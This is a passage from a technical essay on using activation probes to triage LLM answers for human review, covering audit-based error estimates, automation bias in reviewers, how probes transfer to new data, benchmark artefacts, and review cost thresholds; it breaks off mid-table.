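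Random labels can also correct more complicated estimates. Suppose a researcher has a model mark thousands of comments as hate speech or not, and then uses regression to compare platforms. If the model makes more mistakes on one platform than on another, the comparison will be off. *Beyond Hard Labels* tests a correction in which people label a random subset of the texts and every text i receives the value

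Ỹ_i = g_i + (S_i / π_i) · (Y_i − g_i)

Here g_i is the model's label or a prediction based on it, Y_i is the human label, π_i is the chance that text i enters the human sample, and S_i is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the model wrongly marks ten harmless comments as hate speech, so g is 1 and Y is 0 for each. If people label one comment in ten, on average they label one of these ten, and its corrected value is 1 + 10 · (0 − 1) = −9. The other nine keep the value 1, so the ten values sum to 0, which is the correct total even though each value is wrong.

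The formula works only if every answer has some chance of being selected. Without an audit, π is zero for every unflagged answer. Once the team audits a random 100 of the 800 unflagged answers, π is 1 for flagged answers and 1/8 for the rest, and the estimated number of errors is 135 + 8 · 21 = 303. A team can therefore use a filter and still get an unbiased estimate of the error rate, as long as it also checks a random sample of the unflagged answers.

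*Beyond Hard Labels* compares the methods on three collections of texts, with 2,000 random draws of human labels for each. The table gives the results for Qwen3-32B. Its last three columns show the typical error in the regression coefficients, in percentage points. For the combined estimate, a small regression predicts the human label from the model's probabilities, and that prediction serves as g.

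| Task | Texts with human labels | Model alone | People alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion in news sentences | 100 of 3,575 | 16.80 | 12.35 | 11.30 |
| Hate speech | 300 of 2,974 | 3.84 | 5.23 | 4.78 |
| Type of protest event | 450 of 4,271 | 4.06 | 5.19 | 4.30 |

For all three models and all three tasks, the combined estimate beat the human labels alone by 8% to 21%. But on the protest data, each model's uncorrected probabilities did even better. The correction removes bias but adds random error from the small human sample, so it isn't worth making when the bias is small. Without human labels, a researcher can't tell whether the bias is small or, as in the first row, large enough to make relying on the model alone a serious mistake.

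None of this fixes individual answers. An accurate estimate of how many figures are wrong doesn't help an investor who receives one of the 300 wrong ones. The correction also carries over any mistakes that the sample's labelers share.

### What people do with a suggested answer

Audits and corrections both depend on people recognising errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it, and notes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Anchoring is a related problem in which a person's judgment stays close to the first answer they see.

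Yi cites two studies on these risks. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations by theme, with five people per excerpt. On the main dataset, the majority of workers without help chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 proposed. When workers could see the proposals, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. Workers who saw the proposals were no faster, but most of these groups felt more confident in their answers.

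This also made the model look much better. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against labels from unassisted workers and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its proposals. Human-agreement labels from a review queue have the same problem, because reviewers see the model's answer before they judge it. A probe trained on those labels may learn to predict what people accept when it is suggested to them. The themes were open to interpretation, though, so a worker who moved towards GPT-4's reading wasn't necessarily making a mistake.

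Yi's other source gives less support than the citation implies. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, mention automation bias but take the claim from earlier work. In their own test, specialists recording facts about terrorist incidents adopted the model's suggestions about 60% of the time and finished 25% sooner. Specialists who couldn't see the suggestions gave the same answers more than 55% of the time, so those who could see them may often have adopted answers they would have given anyway.

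*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to reviewing Wang's financial answers. In it, 2,784 people saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that the screen attributed to an AI, though the researchers had prepared the figures by hand. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so errors were nearly as common as in the queue of 200.

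| Type of error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the reporting rules | 31% |

A number copied from the wrong column, as in the earlier revenue example, belongs in the second row. Reviewers are useful if they catch 77% of such errors, but at 31% they let through most of the errors the filter flags.

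People rejected fewer figures when Beck and colleagues required them to type in the right value after each rejection. They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so overall accuracy hardly changed. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and neither did the accuracy of the first three suggestions. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did.

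Experts may be less prone to automation bias, but they still show it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested specialists on their own kind of work, whereas five of the nine used crowdworkers with little at stake. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

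### Rare errors and false alarms

People are also more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in visual search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (which is not about activation probes) cites the same effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners. The exact miss rates probably don't carry over to written answers, because looking for a knife in an X-ray isn't much like checking a calculation, and the targets are rarer than errors in answers. In cancer screening, targets are present in well under 1% of cases, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026).

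The direction of the effect still matters for an audit, because unflagged answers contain fewer errors than flagged ones. If auditors miss one error in five, the 21% error rate they observe means the true rate is about 26%. If they miss three in ten, 300 checks that find no errors put the upper bound on the error rate at 1.4% instead of 1%.

Airports deal with rare targets partly by inserting fake threats into X-ray images, as *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes. A team could similarly plant answers it knows are wrong, which would make errors less rare and show how many its reviewers miss. It could also mix the audit sample into the ordinary queue and hide the probe scores, so that reviewers don't know which answers the filter passed. Hiding the scores might help because, as *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*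 suggests, a precise-looking figure such as "87%" may anchor a person's judgment before they have read the text.

Too many false alarms can have the opposite effect, making people ignore warnings. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research on automation in which false alarms often led people to stop using an aid. People who did rely on one missed problems it hadn't flagged. If two of every three flagged answers are wrong, reviewers have little reason to lose patience. But if there are seven false alarms for each real error, as in the earlier example of a model that was wrong 3% of the time, they may start approving answers without much thought after a few hours.

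### Showing two answers instead of one

Yi's alternative to a confidence score is to have two models from different companies transcribe the same page. The system accepts the result where they agree, and where they differ, a person sees both versions beside the original image and chooses between them. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

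On one page with 380 fields, the individual models got between 4.4% and 14.1% of words wrong. After one round of human decisions, the error rate was 0.8% for one pair and 3.0% for the other, and after the final review it was 0.3%. Using a second pair also gave some protection against human error. One person had accidentally left every field of an entry blank, and comparing the two pairs' results revealed the mistake.

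Yi argues that two conflicting versions reduce anchoring because neither is presented as the suggested answer, but didn't test this. One of the two errors that survived suggests a limit. The directory gives the name "Taibout", broken across two lines by a hyphen. Three of the four models read it as "Taitbout" and the fourth as "Taihout". The person deciding between "Taitbout" and "Taihout" chose "Taitbout", which the other pair of models had already agreed on, so the error passed both layers. Agreement between models is itself a filter, and it also misses errors that the models share.

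Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult two-choice questions and let them question a language model that was right three times in four. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. These people moved less towards the model's own choice, and in an exploratory analysis they did better when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. The probabilities they gave for their final answers were less accurate than the other group's.

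In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators make their own judgment before they see the model's. This keeps their first judgment independent, and the model's judgment can then reveal things they overlooked. But reviewers have to answer every question from scratch, which takes much of the time a filter is supposed to save.

### Whether full review escapes these problems

Reviewing every answer quickly can correct more errors than reviewing filtered answers carefully when the filter misses more than half of the errors. Defenders of a filter can reply that people who review everything make the same mistakes and have less time for each answer, but they don't need to recognise as large a share of the errors. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 300 errors, and the reviewers have 1,000 minutes. With the filter, they spend five minutes on each of 200 answers, which contain 135 of the errors. If they recognise 80%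 of those, they correct 108. Without the filter, they spend one minute on each answer and need to recognise only 36% of the 300 errors to correct the same number.

Full review also means that hurried reviewers check 700 correct answers instead of 65. If they wrongly reject one correct answer in twenty, they reject 35 under full review and about three under filtered review. The risk is real when reviewers know little about the subject. Overall, Recchia and colleagues' participants were right on 71% of questions after questioning the model, while the model alone was right on 75% of the same questions. However, the participants weren't allowed to consult other sources, and a reviewer with the company's filing open should do better.

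In practice, full review tends to turn into partial review. In a survey of health professionals, *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* found that they checked an average of 70% of AI-drafted text, even though most had seen these tools make clinically relevant errors. Some may have skipped only passages they had good reason to trust, but those who skipped text were still choosing what to review by their own untested methods, with no record of what went unchecked.

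Long runs of correct answers may also dull attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised AI agents whose work sometimes contained defects that weren't obvious. Participants resolved 12 of 24 of these defects right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but if the pattern is real, it favours a queue in which most answers are wrong. A person reading everything from a model that errs 3% of the time reads about 32 correct answers between errors.

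None of these experiments had people review answers ranked by a probe, so they can't show which effect is larger. A direct trial would give three groups of reviewers equal time with answers from the same model. One group would review the fifth of the answers with the lowest probe scores, another a random fifth, and the third all of them. The researchers would need to know the right answers in advance and count both the errors each group fixed and the correct answers it made wrong.

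## Does the probe's score hold up on new material?

Teams train a probe on one set of answers and then use it on others, which may cover new subjects, follow a different format or come from an updated model. Training favours any pattern in the activations that correlates with the labels. If that pattern reflects correctness itself, low scores should still indicate errors in the new answers. But errors in the training data may also correlate with something else, such as obscure names or long answers. A probe that has learned to detect obscure names will seem to detect errors until the team uses it on material where the names are familiar and the errors have another cause.

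### Predicting errors from the question alone

A model's activations before it starts writing an answer can reflect how hard the question is or how familiar its subject is, but not a mistake the model makes while writing. Testing a probe that uses only these activations shows how well errors can be predicted without information about the answer.

Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the activations at the last token of the question, once over the questions that the model went on to answer correctly and once over those it got wrong. The probe measures where a new question falls along the line between the two averages:

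w = μ_correct − μ_wrong

score = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

Here h is the activation vector for the new question and μ is the midpoint between the averages, so a positive score means the question lies on the correct side.

They fitted this direction on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and applied it unchanged to other material. For comparison, they trained a classifier on question embeddings, which are vectors that a separate OpenAI model computes to summarise each question. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

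| Questions | Probe | Question-text classifier | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (held-out questions) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

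On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a team working only with trivia wouldn't need activations. On the other factual questions, the probe kept most of its accuracy while the text classifier lost much of its accuracy. This is good evidence that the activations contain information more general than vocabulary. But on GSM8K, where each problem takes several steps, all three methods did about as well as guessing.

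Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the score as a measure of confidence, because questions to which a model replied "I don't know" tended to score lowest. The score could also reflect how familiar the subject is. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The highest-scoring errors included the birth year of A. A. Milne, which the model gave as 1892 instead of 1882, so a reviewer who started with the lowest scores would find that error among the last.

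Activations do contain a signal about errors in maths, but the direction that works for trivia doesn't pick it up on GSM8K. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained question-only probes on maths problems and tested them on maths problems. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, the average AUROC over three benchmarks was 0.84. A classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.64, and question length alone reached 0.61.

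Lugoloobi and colleagues also used about 4,000 contest problems whose difficulty for people was known from students' results. Linear probes predicted this human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Human difficulty is evidently easier to extract from the activations than the model's success rate.

How much a probe gains from reading the finished answer depends on the model. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two open models write programs and trained probes to predict whether each program would pass its tests. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, a probe on the last token of the problem had an AUROC of 0.891, and one on the last token of the program had 0.895. For gpt-oss-20b, moving the probe from the problem to the program raised the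 AUROC from 0.720 to 0.864.

A score based on difficulty still helps a review queue, but how much it helps depends on the mix of questions. Suppose 500 questions are easy, with 10% of the answers wrong, and 500 are hard, with 50% wrong. A score that only separates hard questions from easy ones has an AUROC of 0.74, about what Wang's probe achieved on TAT-QA. If the next batch contains only hard questions, they all get the same score and the AUROC is 0.5. An AUROC alone can't show how much of a probe's success comes from recognising hard questions.

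### Comparing a probe with the written reasoning

When a model reasons at length, a person or a simple program can also look for signs of trouble in the text. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* compares a probe with a classifier that uses eleven features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks. On hard maths problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, while the text classifier's was 0.78 and 0.77, respectively. The researchers had decided in advance to count only a lead of 0.05 or more as evidence that a probe uses information beyond the text, and both leads were smaller than that. Adding the probe's score to the text features did improve detection, so the probe wasn't merely duplicating them.

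The same study examined what kind of failure a low score indicates. The researchers restarted the model from intermediate points in each wrong piece of reasoning and checked whether it could still reach the right answer. Some failures were near misses, where the model could recover from every point they tried. In others, a single step ruined a solution that had been recoverable until then. At 8 billion parameters, the probe gave a randomly chosen ruined solution a higher, safer-looking score than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. A second probe, trained differently on the same activations, did so only 40% of the time. How a team trains its probe therefore affects the order in which reviewers see these failures.

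A probe would save reviewers more time if it could also point to the faulty step. The study compares several probes with a rule that ignores the activations altogether:

predicted step = round(f · (L − 1))

L is the number of steps and f is a fraction fitted on other problems. The rule works fairly well because the faulty step typically comes 70% to 75% of the way through. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. For the larger model, the only probe tested did worse than the rule with all five random seeds. An average of several probes beat the rule under one of two training schemes, so the activations probably contain some information about where the reasoning failed.

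The labels may have hidden more of the signal. Each label came from 4 to 16 restarts at about every second step, which leaves the position of the faulty step uncertain. The training and test problems came from the same two collections, so the probes had trouble with this task even without a change of material.

### How benchmarks inflate the scores

Some published scores are high because of how researchers built the test. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 methods of detecting hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported, on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a hallucinated one. A probe can then succeed by picking up differences in wording, which it won't find when a model answers a customer's question.

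The paper's own probe, DRIFT, uses how activations change from one layer to another. Its AUROC was 0.96 with Llama-3.3-70B on HaluEval, one of the four affected datasets, but fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same benchmark.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also built a control that compares the words of the hallucinated and reference answers without using activations. It scored 0.98 on HaluEval, and they conclude that probes with similar scores there only detect wording. The control doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it uses the reference answer, which a live filter doesn't have. The fall from 0.96 to 0.62 is stronger evidence, since only the source of the answers changed.

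The two remaining datasets contain answers that models wrote freely. On HaluBench, which covers several fields, DRIFT and a linear version of Azaria and Mitchell's classifier both reached 0.91. On RAGTruth, where models answer from retrieved documents and experts mark the unsupported claims, they scored 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

The paper's text and tables report different results for both datasets. According to the text, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists 0.78 for a method that measures how much activations vary over ten sampled answers. The text also reports about 0.50 for the wording control on freely written answers, but the table lists 0.77 for it on HaluBench. If the table is right, wording may explain some of the 0.91.

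The poor result on RAGTruth may be partly due to the small amount of data. About 400 of the dataset's 500 answers were available for training, while DRIFT computes 49,164 numbers for each answer. Huang and colleagues' filter at Capital One also scored answers based on retrieved documents and had an AUROC of 0.772, so activations can help with this task.

The method of grading can inflate results too. Many studies of hallucination detection grade answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and count anything below 0.3 as wrong. Suppose the reference is "Hartford" and a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford". One of its six words matches, so precision is 1/6, recall is 1, and the combined score is

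2 · (1/6) · 1 / (1/6 + 1) = 0.29

The grading program marks this correct answer as wrong. If the answer were a four-word sentence, it would score 0.40 and pass. A detector that responds to length will therefore seem to detect errors, and a probe trained on such labels may learn to flag long answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measures the effect by regrading the same answers with GPT-4o-mini. For Mistral-7B on questions that people had typed into Google, regrading lowered the AUROC of a detector based on token probabilities from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9% because it divides by the lower score, but relative to the original score the drop is 31%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same detector's average score over three datasets was about the same under both grading methods.

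Three people then judged 200 of the answers. Their verdicts agreed much better with GPT-4o-mini's grades (0.723 on the paper's agreement measure) than with ROUGE's (0.142). The sample included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary material. The study didn't test any trained probes, but probes depend even more on the grading because they use it for training as well as testing.

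### What a credible test should include

A team can check for each of these problems before relying on a probe. The table lists the main controls and what else might explain a good score if a control is skipped.

| Control | What might otherwise explain a good score |
|---|---|
| Test on answers the monitored model wrote itself, with no reference answer in the prompt | Wording of the supplied answers |
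| Train a text classifier on the same labels, with answer length as one of its inputs | Vocabulary, length or format |
| Train a second probe on the question alone | Difficulty or familiarity of the question |
| Rank several answers to the same question | Difficulty of the question |
| Compare with token probabilities and P(True) | Doubt that the output already shows |
| Have people check a sample of the labels | Quirks of the grading program |
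| Repeat with a random-weight model and with shuffled labels | Surface features, or a flaw in the test procedure |
| Keep related questions in the same fold | Overlap between training and test data |
| Test on material from a source not used in training | Patterns specific to one dataset |

Wang's study includes most of these controls but lacks the text classifier, which the maths results above suggest can come close to a probe.

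### Changing the dataset or the task

Researchers disagree about how well probes transfer, partly because they test different kinds of changes between training and test data. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to compare them under the same conditions. They fixed the amount of training data at 1,800 examples and varied only how closely it resembled the test data. Three of the six test sets require short answers to questions, and the other three require longer text, either answers to medical questions or summaries of news articles.

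They measured each method with the prediction-rejection ratio, which compares its ranking with a random one and a perfect one. They removed the answers that a method ranked as least reliable, step by step, and averaged the quality of those that remained. With A standing for this average,

ratio = (A_method − A_random) / (A_perfect − A_random)

A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one 0, so these figures can't be compared directly with AUROC. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes are small neural networks of the kind Azaria and Mitchell used. The token-probability column uses the probability the model gave to its whole answer. This measure involves no training, so it never changes.

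| Probe trained on | Short answers: middle layer | Short answers: last layer | Short answers: token probability | Long answers: middle layer | Long answers: token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.32 | −0.01 |
| Several other datasets, same and different tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.57 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
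| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.01 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer probe has a small lead over token probabilities within the dataset it was trained on, but loses that lead after any change. Wang's probe behaved similarly when moved between the two financial benchmarks. For Gemma-2-9B, token probabilities were ahead even without a change, at 0.64 against 0.58. Stacey and colleagues tested ten other trained methods, and only one, which also uses token probabilities, ever beat token probabilities alone on short answers from a new dataset. It did so with Llama under the mildest change, scoring 0.59.

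On long answers, token probabilities are not a useful alternative to the probe because they rank the answers no better than chance. But the probe's advantage almost disappears on new material.

These findings look less favourable than those of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probe transferred from trivia to cities and birth years. Their questions varied less, since all except the maths ones asked for short facts, and they had tens of thousands of training questions. They also didn't compare the probe with token probabilities, the strongest alternative in the table.

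### Why the scores stop working

To test whether new material lacks the signal, Stacey and colleagues trained and tested linear probes within each dataset, and these still performed well. The activations for long and short answers, and for questions and summaries, all contain information about correctness, but how they relate to correctness seems to differ from one kind of material to another.

Suppose a model answering trivia questions makes most of its mistakes about obscure people, and some direction in its activations reflects how well known a person is. A probe trained on trivia will give that direction a large weight. When the same model summarises news articles, the article supplies the names, so obscurity no longer predicts mistakes. The errors now come from mixing up who did what, and nothing in the trivia training would have led the probe to weight the activations that reflect such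 mix-ups.

Some design choices make a probe much less fragile, but the benefit barely shows in a test on familiar material. Across two models and three datasets, a probe on the last answer token scored 0.57 on average within its own dataset, and one that averages over all the answer's tokens scored 0.58. When the task changed, they scored 0.09 and 0.25. The choice of layer has a similar effect, as the table shows for short answers. These results suggest that Wang's design is sensible, since it averages over tokens and takes them from two-thirds of the way through the model. Elaborate probe architectures made little difference, although linear probes, which most studies in this field use, could be less robust than small neural networks.

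A probe's score also depends on how the answers are graded. Stacey and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, a small model that estimates whether a text is consistent with a reference. When they graded the short answers with an LLM judge instead, the middle-layer probe trained on several datasets from another task scored 0.48, up from 0.35. For long answers, the effect of changing the grader depended on which one had supplied the training labels. A probe trained on the LLM judge's labels scored −0.08 when AlignScore did the grading, even on the dataset it was trained on, compared with 0.39 for one trained on AlignScore's labels. Probes trained on AlignScore's labels and tested on their own datasets did as well under the LLM judge as under AlignScore, averaging 0.33 and 0.32 over the three sets of long answers. For a team that uses human-agreement labels, this suggests that new reviewing rules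 or a new group of reviewers can lower a probe's score even if the questions and the model stay the same.

Stacey and colleagues advise researchers to compare probes with token probabilities and a simple middle-layer network, test both small and large changes, include short and long answers, reuse existing test sets, and publish failures. More than half of the papers they surveyed tested only one kind of change, and 46% left out a strong baseline that needs no training. Their own experiments used only modest-sized models, so larger ones might behave differently.

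### Programs in a new language

Computer code allows a cleaner test, because researchers can change the programming language while keeping the same kind of problem. Campos and colleagues trained probes on solutions in Python, C++ or Java and tested them on solutions to different problems in another of these languages. They also trained probes on one benchmark and tested them on another, using LiveCodeBench, which has algorithm puzzles, and BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries.

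Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether its own programs were correct. Campos and colleagues trained two types of probe. One predicts whether the program passes its tests, and the other predicts whether the model's yes-or-no verdict is right, which is closer to the LLM judges discussed earlier. The table gives AUROC for the probes and, for comparison, for output confidence (the probability of the model's answer). The benchmark columns show transfer from LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench first, then the reverse.

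| Predicts | Model | Probe, same language | Probe, new language | Confidence, new language | Probe, new benchmark | Confidence, new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program is correct | Qwen3-Coder | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.66, 0.70 | 0.65, 0.82 |
| Program is correct | gpt-oss | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58, 0.69 | 0.65, 0.72 |
| Verdict is right | Qwen3-Coder | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.48, 0.52 | 0.55, 0.67 |
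| Verdict is right | gpt-oss | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.60, 0.54 |

The probes' scores drop by 0.09 to 0.17 on a new language, which removes most of their lead over confidence except on gpt-oss's verdicts. The scores drop further on a new benchmark. Probes that predict program correctness are still somewhat useful there, though confidence does as well or better in nearly every case. Probes that predict whether a verdict is right do about as well as chance.

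The ability to recognise hard problems accounts for most of what carries over to new material. When the language changed, the AUROC for program correctness across all the methods ranged from 0.67 to 0.81 for ranking programs for different problems together, but only from 0.58 to 0.64 for ranking programs for the same problem. The scores are therefore better for choosing which problems to run tests on than for choosing the best of several solutions.

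Campos and colleagues also tried to find the part of the activations that controls the verdict, on the theory that a cause should transfer better than something that merely goes along with correct answers. They copied part of one program's activations into the model's run on another program:

h_new = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)

R selects six directions in the activation space. Training adjusts R until the copied part makes the model give the source program's verdict instead of the original one. A probe then uses only those six directions.

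For Qwen3-Coder's verdicts, this probe had an AUROC of 0.73 in a new language, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary probe. Six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61, so the gain didn't come from using fewer numbers. However, the method had no advantage for gpt-oss or for predicting program correctness. It may lead to sturdier probes, but it helped in only one of four combinations of model and purpose, which is too few to rely on.

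### When the model changes

A probe is fitted to one version of a model, and further training can change what each entry in the activation vector represents. If the new model's vectors have a different length, the old probe can't run and the team will notice at once. An update that keeps the length is riskier, because the old probe will still produce plausible scores. An update may also fix the mistakes that the probe was good at finding and introduce others. Optimising a model against a probe can weaken the signal the probe relies on.

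Training a new probe may not restore the old performance either. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at three levels of reasoning effort and trained a new question-only probe for each. From the lowest to the highest level, the model's accuracy on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network did better at the highest level, with 0.76, after dropping to 0.67 at the middle level. A setting that makes a model more accurate can therefore make its remaining errors harder to predict. The model's weights stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't measure how well an old probe works after a model update.

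The same method also gives different results on different models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT separately on twelve models, and its AUROC on HaluBench ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. Numerical precision can matter too. Qwen3-32B produced invalid activations on one dataset when they loaded it at 4 bits to save memory, so they had to repeat the run at 8 bits.

After an update, the team should therefore have the new model answer a set of test questions, label those answers and compare the old probe with a retrained one and with token probabilities. It can't reuse the old labels, because they describe answers that the new model may never give. Labelling is quick if the questions have known answers. With human-agreement labels, reviewers have to read a new batch of answers after each update, which may be every few months.

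### What supporters of probes can reply

Supporters can accept most of these findings and argue that teams should maintain a probe rather than expect it to work everywhere. The simplest way to do this is to train it on varied data. In Stacey and colleagues' test on short answers, the middle-layer probe scored 0.46 when trained on several datasets and 0.26 when trained on the same number of examples from a single dataset from the same task. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the direction learned from TriviaQA, their most varied dataset, transferred best. Even with varied training data, though, Stacey and colleagues' probe scored below token probabilities, which reached 0.57 on those short answers.

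Labels from the new material should help more. The same probe scored 0.63 within its own dataset, and a simple probe may not need many labels. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got solid results on TriviaQA with as few as 160 questions, and McKenzie and colleagues improved their probe with 32 conversations from the new source. Both tasks may be easier than finding errors in long answers. Campos and colleagues leave open whether a few labels from the new material would fix their probes for code.

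A team can also reduce its reliance on the probe automatically as the material becomes less familiar. Stacey and colleagues measured how far each answer's activations h lay from the training data, using a distance that allows for how widely the training activations spread in each direction:

distance = √((h − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − m))

Here m is the mean of the training activations and C is their covariance matrix. The greater an answer's distance, the more weight the method gave to token probabilities. On short answers with Llama, it scored 0.66 on familiar material, better than either signal alone, and 0.57 to 0.61 on new material. Measuring the distance requires no labels, so a team can use it to notice a new type of document on the day it first arrives. But it won't detect a change in what reviewers count as an error.

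Audits of unflagged answers cover that gap because they measure missed errors directly. They are slow, since a hundred checks give only a rough estimate and a team may need several weeks of them to tell a failing probe from an unlucky sample. In the meantime, a team with short answers can go back to token probabilities. That doesn't work for long answers, where the combined method scored between −0.01 and 0.03 on new material with Llama. A team with long answers would lose little by choosing which ones to review at random until it has labels for the new material, and the reviewers' verdicts would give it an unbiased set for training the next probe.

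## Do the savings cover the missed errors?

Even a probe that stays accurate on new material misses some errors. The team saves money only if those errors cost less than the skipped reviews would have. Let r be the cost of reviewing one answer, mostly the reviewer's time, and let c be the cost of one wrong answer that passes unreviewed, such as a refund, a lost customer or a bad investment.

### When a review is worth its cost

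Suppose an answer has a probability p of being wrong, and a reviewer would be certain to notice and fix the error. A review costs r. Accepting the answer unread costs c if it is wrong and nothing if it is right, or p · c on average. The review is the cheaper choice when

r < p · c, which is the same as p > r/c

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $20, the team should review every answer with more than a 25% chance of being wrong. If an error costs $500, the threshold falls to 1%.

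The rule needs calibrated scores, and Wang's are too low because of the equal weighting used in training. The distortion is roughly predictable, though. Qwen3-8B gave 0.699/0.301 = 2.32 correct financial answers for every wrong one, so if s is the raw score,

(1 − p)/p ≈ 2.32 · s/(1 − s)

For a threshold of p = 25%, the left side is 3 and s is about 0.56. A team that treated the raw score as a probability would review every answer scoring below 0.75, which is far too many.

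A small labelled sample can also correct the scores. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pinocchio* with a small model that reads other models' answers and estimates whether they are correct. On four models it hadn't seen in training, 100 labelled answers per model reduced the average calibration error from 0.26 to 0.06.

The rule also assumes that every error costs the same. If costs vary, the team should multiply each answer's p by the cost of an error in that answer. Wang found that the probe's lead over output-level signals was largest for wrong operations and wrong signs. A wrong sign can turn a loss into a profit, so some of the errors the probe is best at finding may also be expensive.

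### A worked case

Wang's triage results for Qwen3-8B include enough figures to work through an example. The costs below are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that reviewers recognise every error.

As in the earlier audit example, reviewers read the 200 lowest-scoring answers out of 1,000 and catch 135 errors. The other 65 reviews go to correct answers, a false-positive rate of 9%. The more exact number of wrong answers is 301, so 166 errors pass, a false-negative rate of 55%. The three policies cost:

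- filter: 200r + 166c
- full review: 1,000r
- no review: 301c

The filter beats no review if the 135 errors it catches would cost more than the 200 reviews, so c must be above about 1.5r. It beats full review if the 166 errors it misses cost less than the 800 reviews it saves, so c must be below about 4.8r. With a $5 review, the filter is the cheapest of the three only if an error costs between about $7.40 and $24. This range is narrow, and many errors in financial work would cost more than $24.

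The filter saves the most when c is about 3.3r. Full review and no review then both cost 1,000r, while the filter costs 750r. For any filter, the saving at this point equals the share of errors caught minus the share of answers reviewed, which for the probe is 45% − 20% = 25%. Reviewing a random 20% of answers would catch about 20% of the errors and save nothing. P(True) catches 37% and saves 17%. Wang also trained a classifier on four output-level signals, using the same labels as the probe, and it caught 38%, which saves 18%. Either of these methods therefore provides most of the probe's saving, and the probe adds 7 or 8 percentage points.

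### How many answers to review

The right review budget depends on how much an error costs, so it may not be 20%. Each batch of answers further down the ranking contains fewer errors, so an error has to cost more to justify reviewing that batch.

| Answers, starting with the lowest scores | Errors per 100 | Worth reviewing if c is above |
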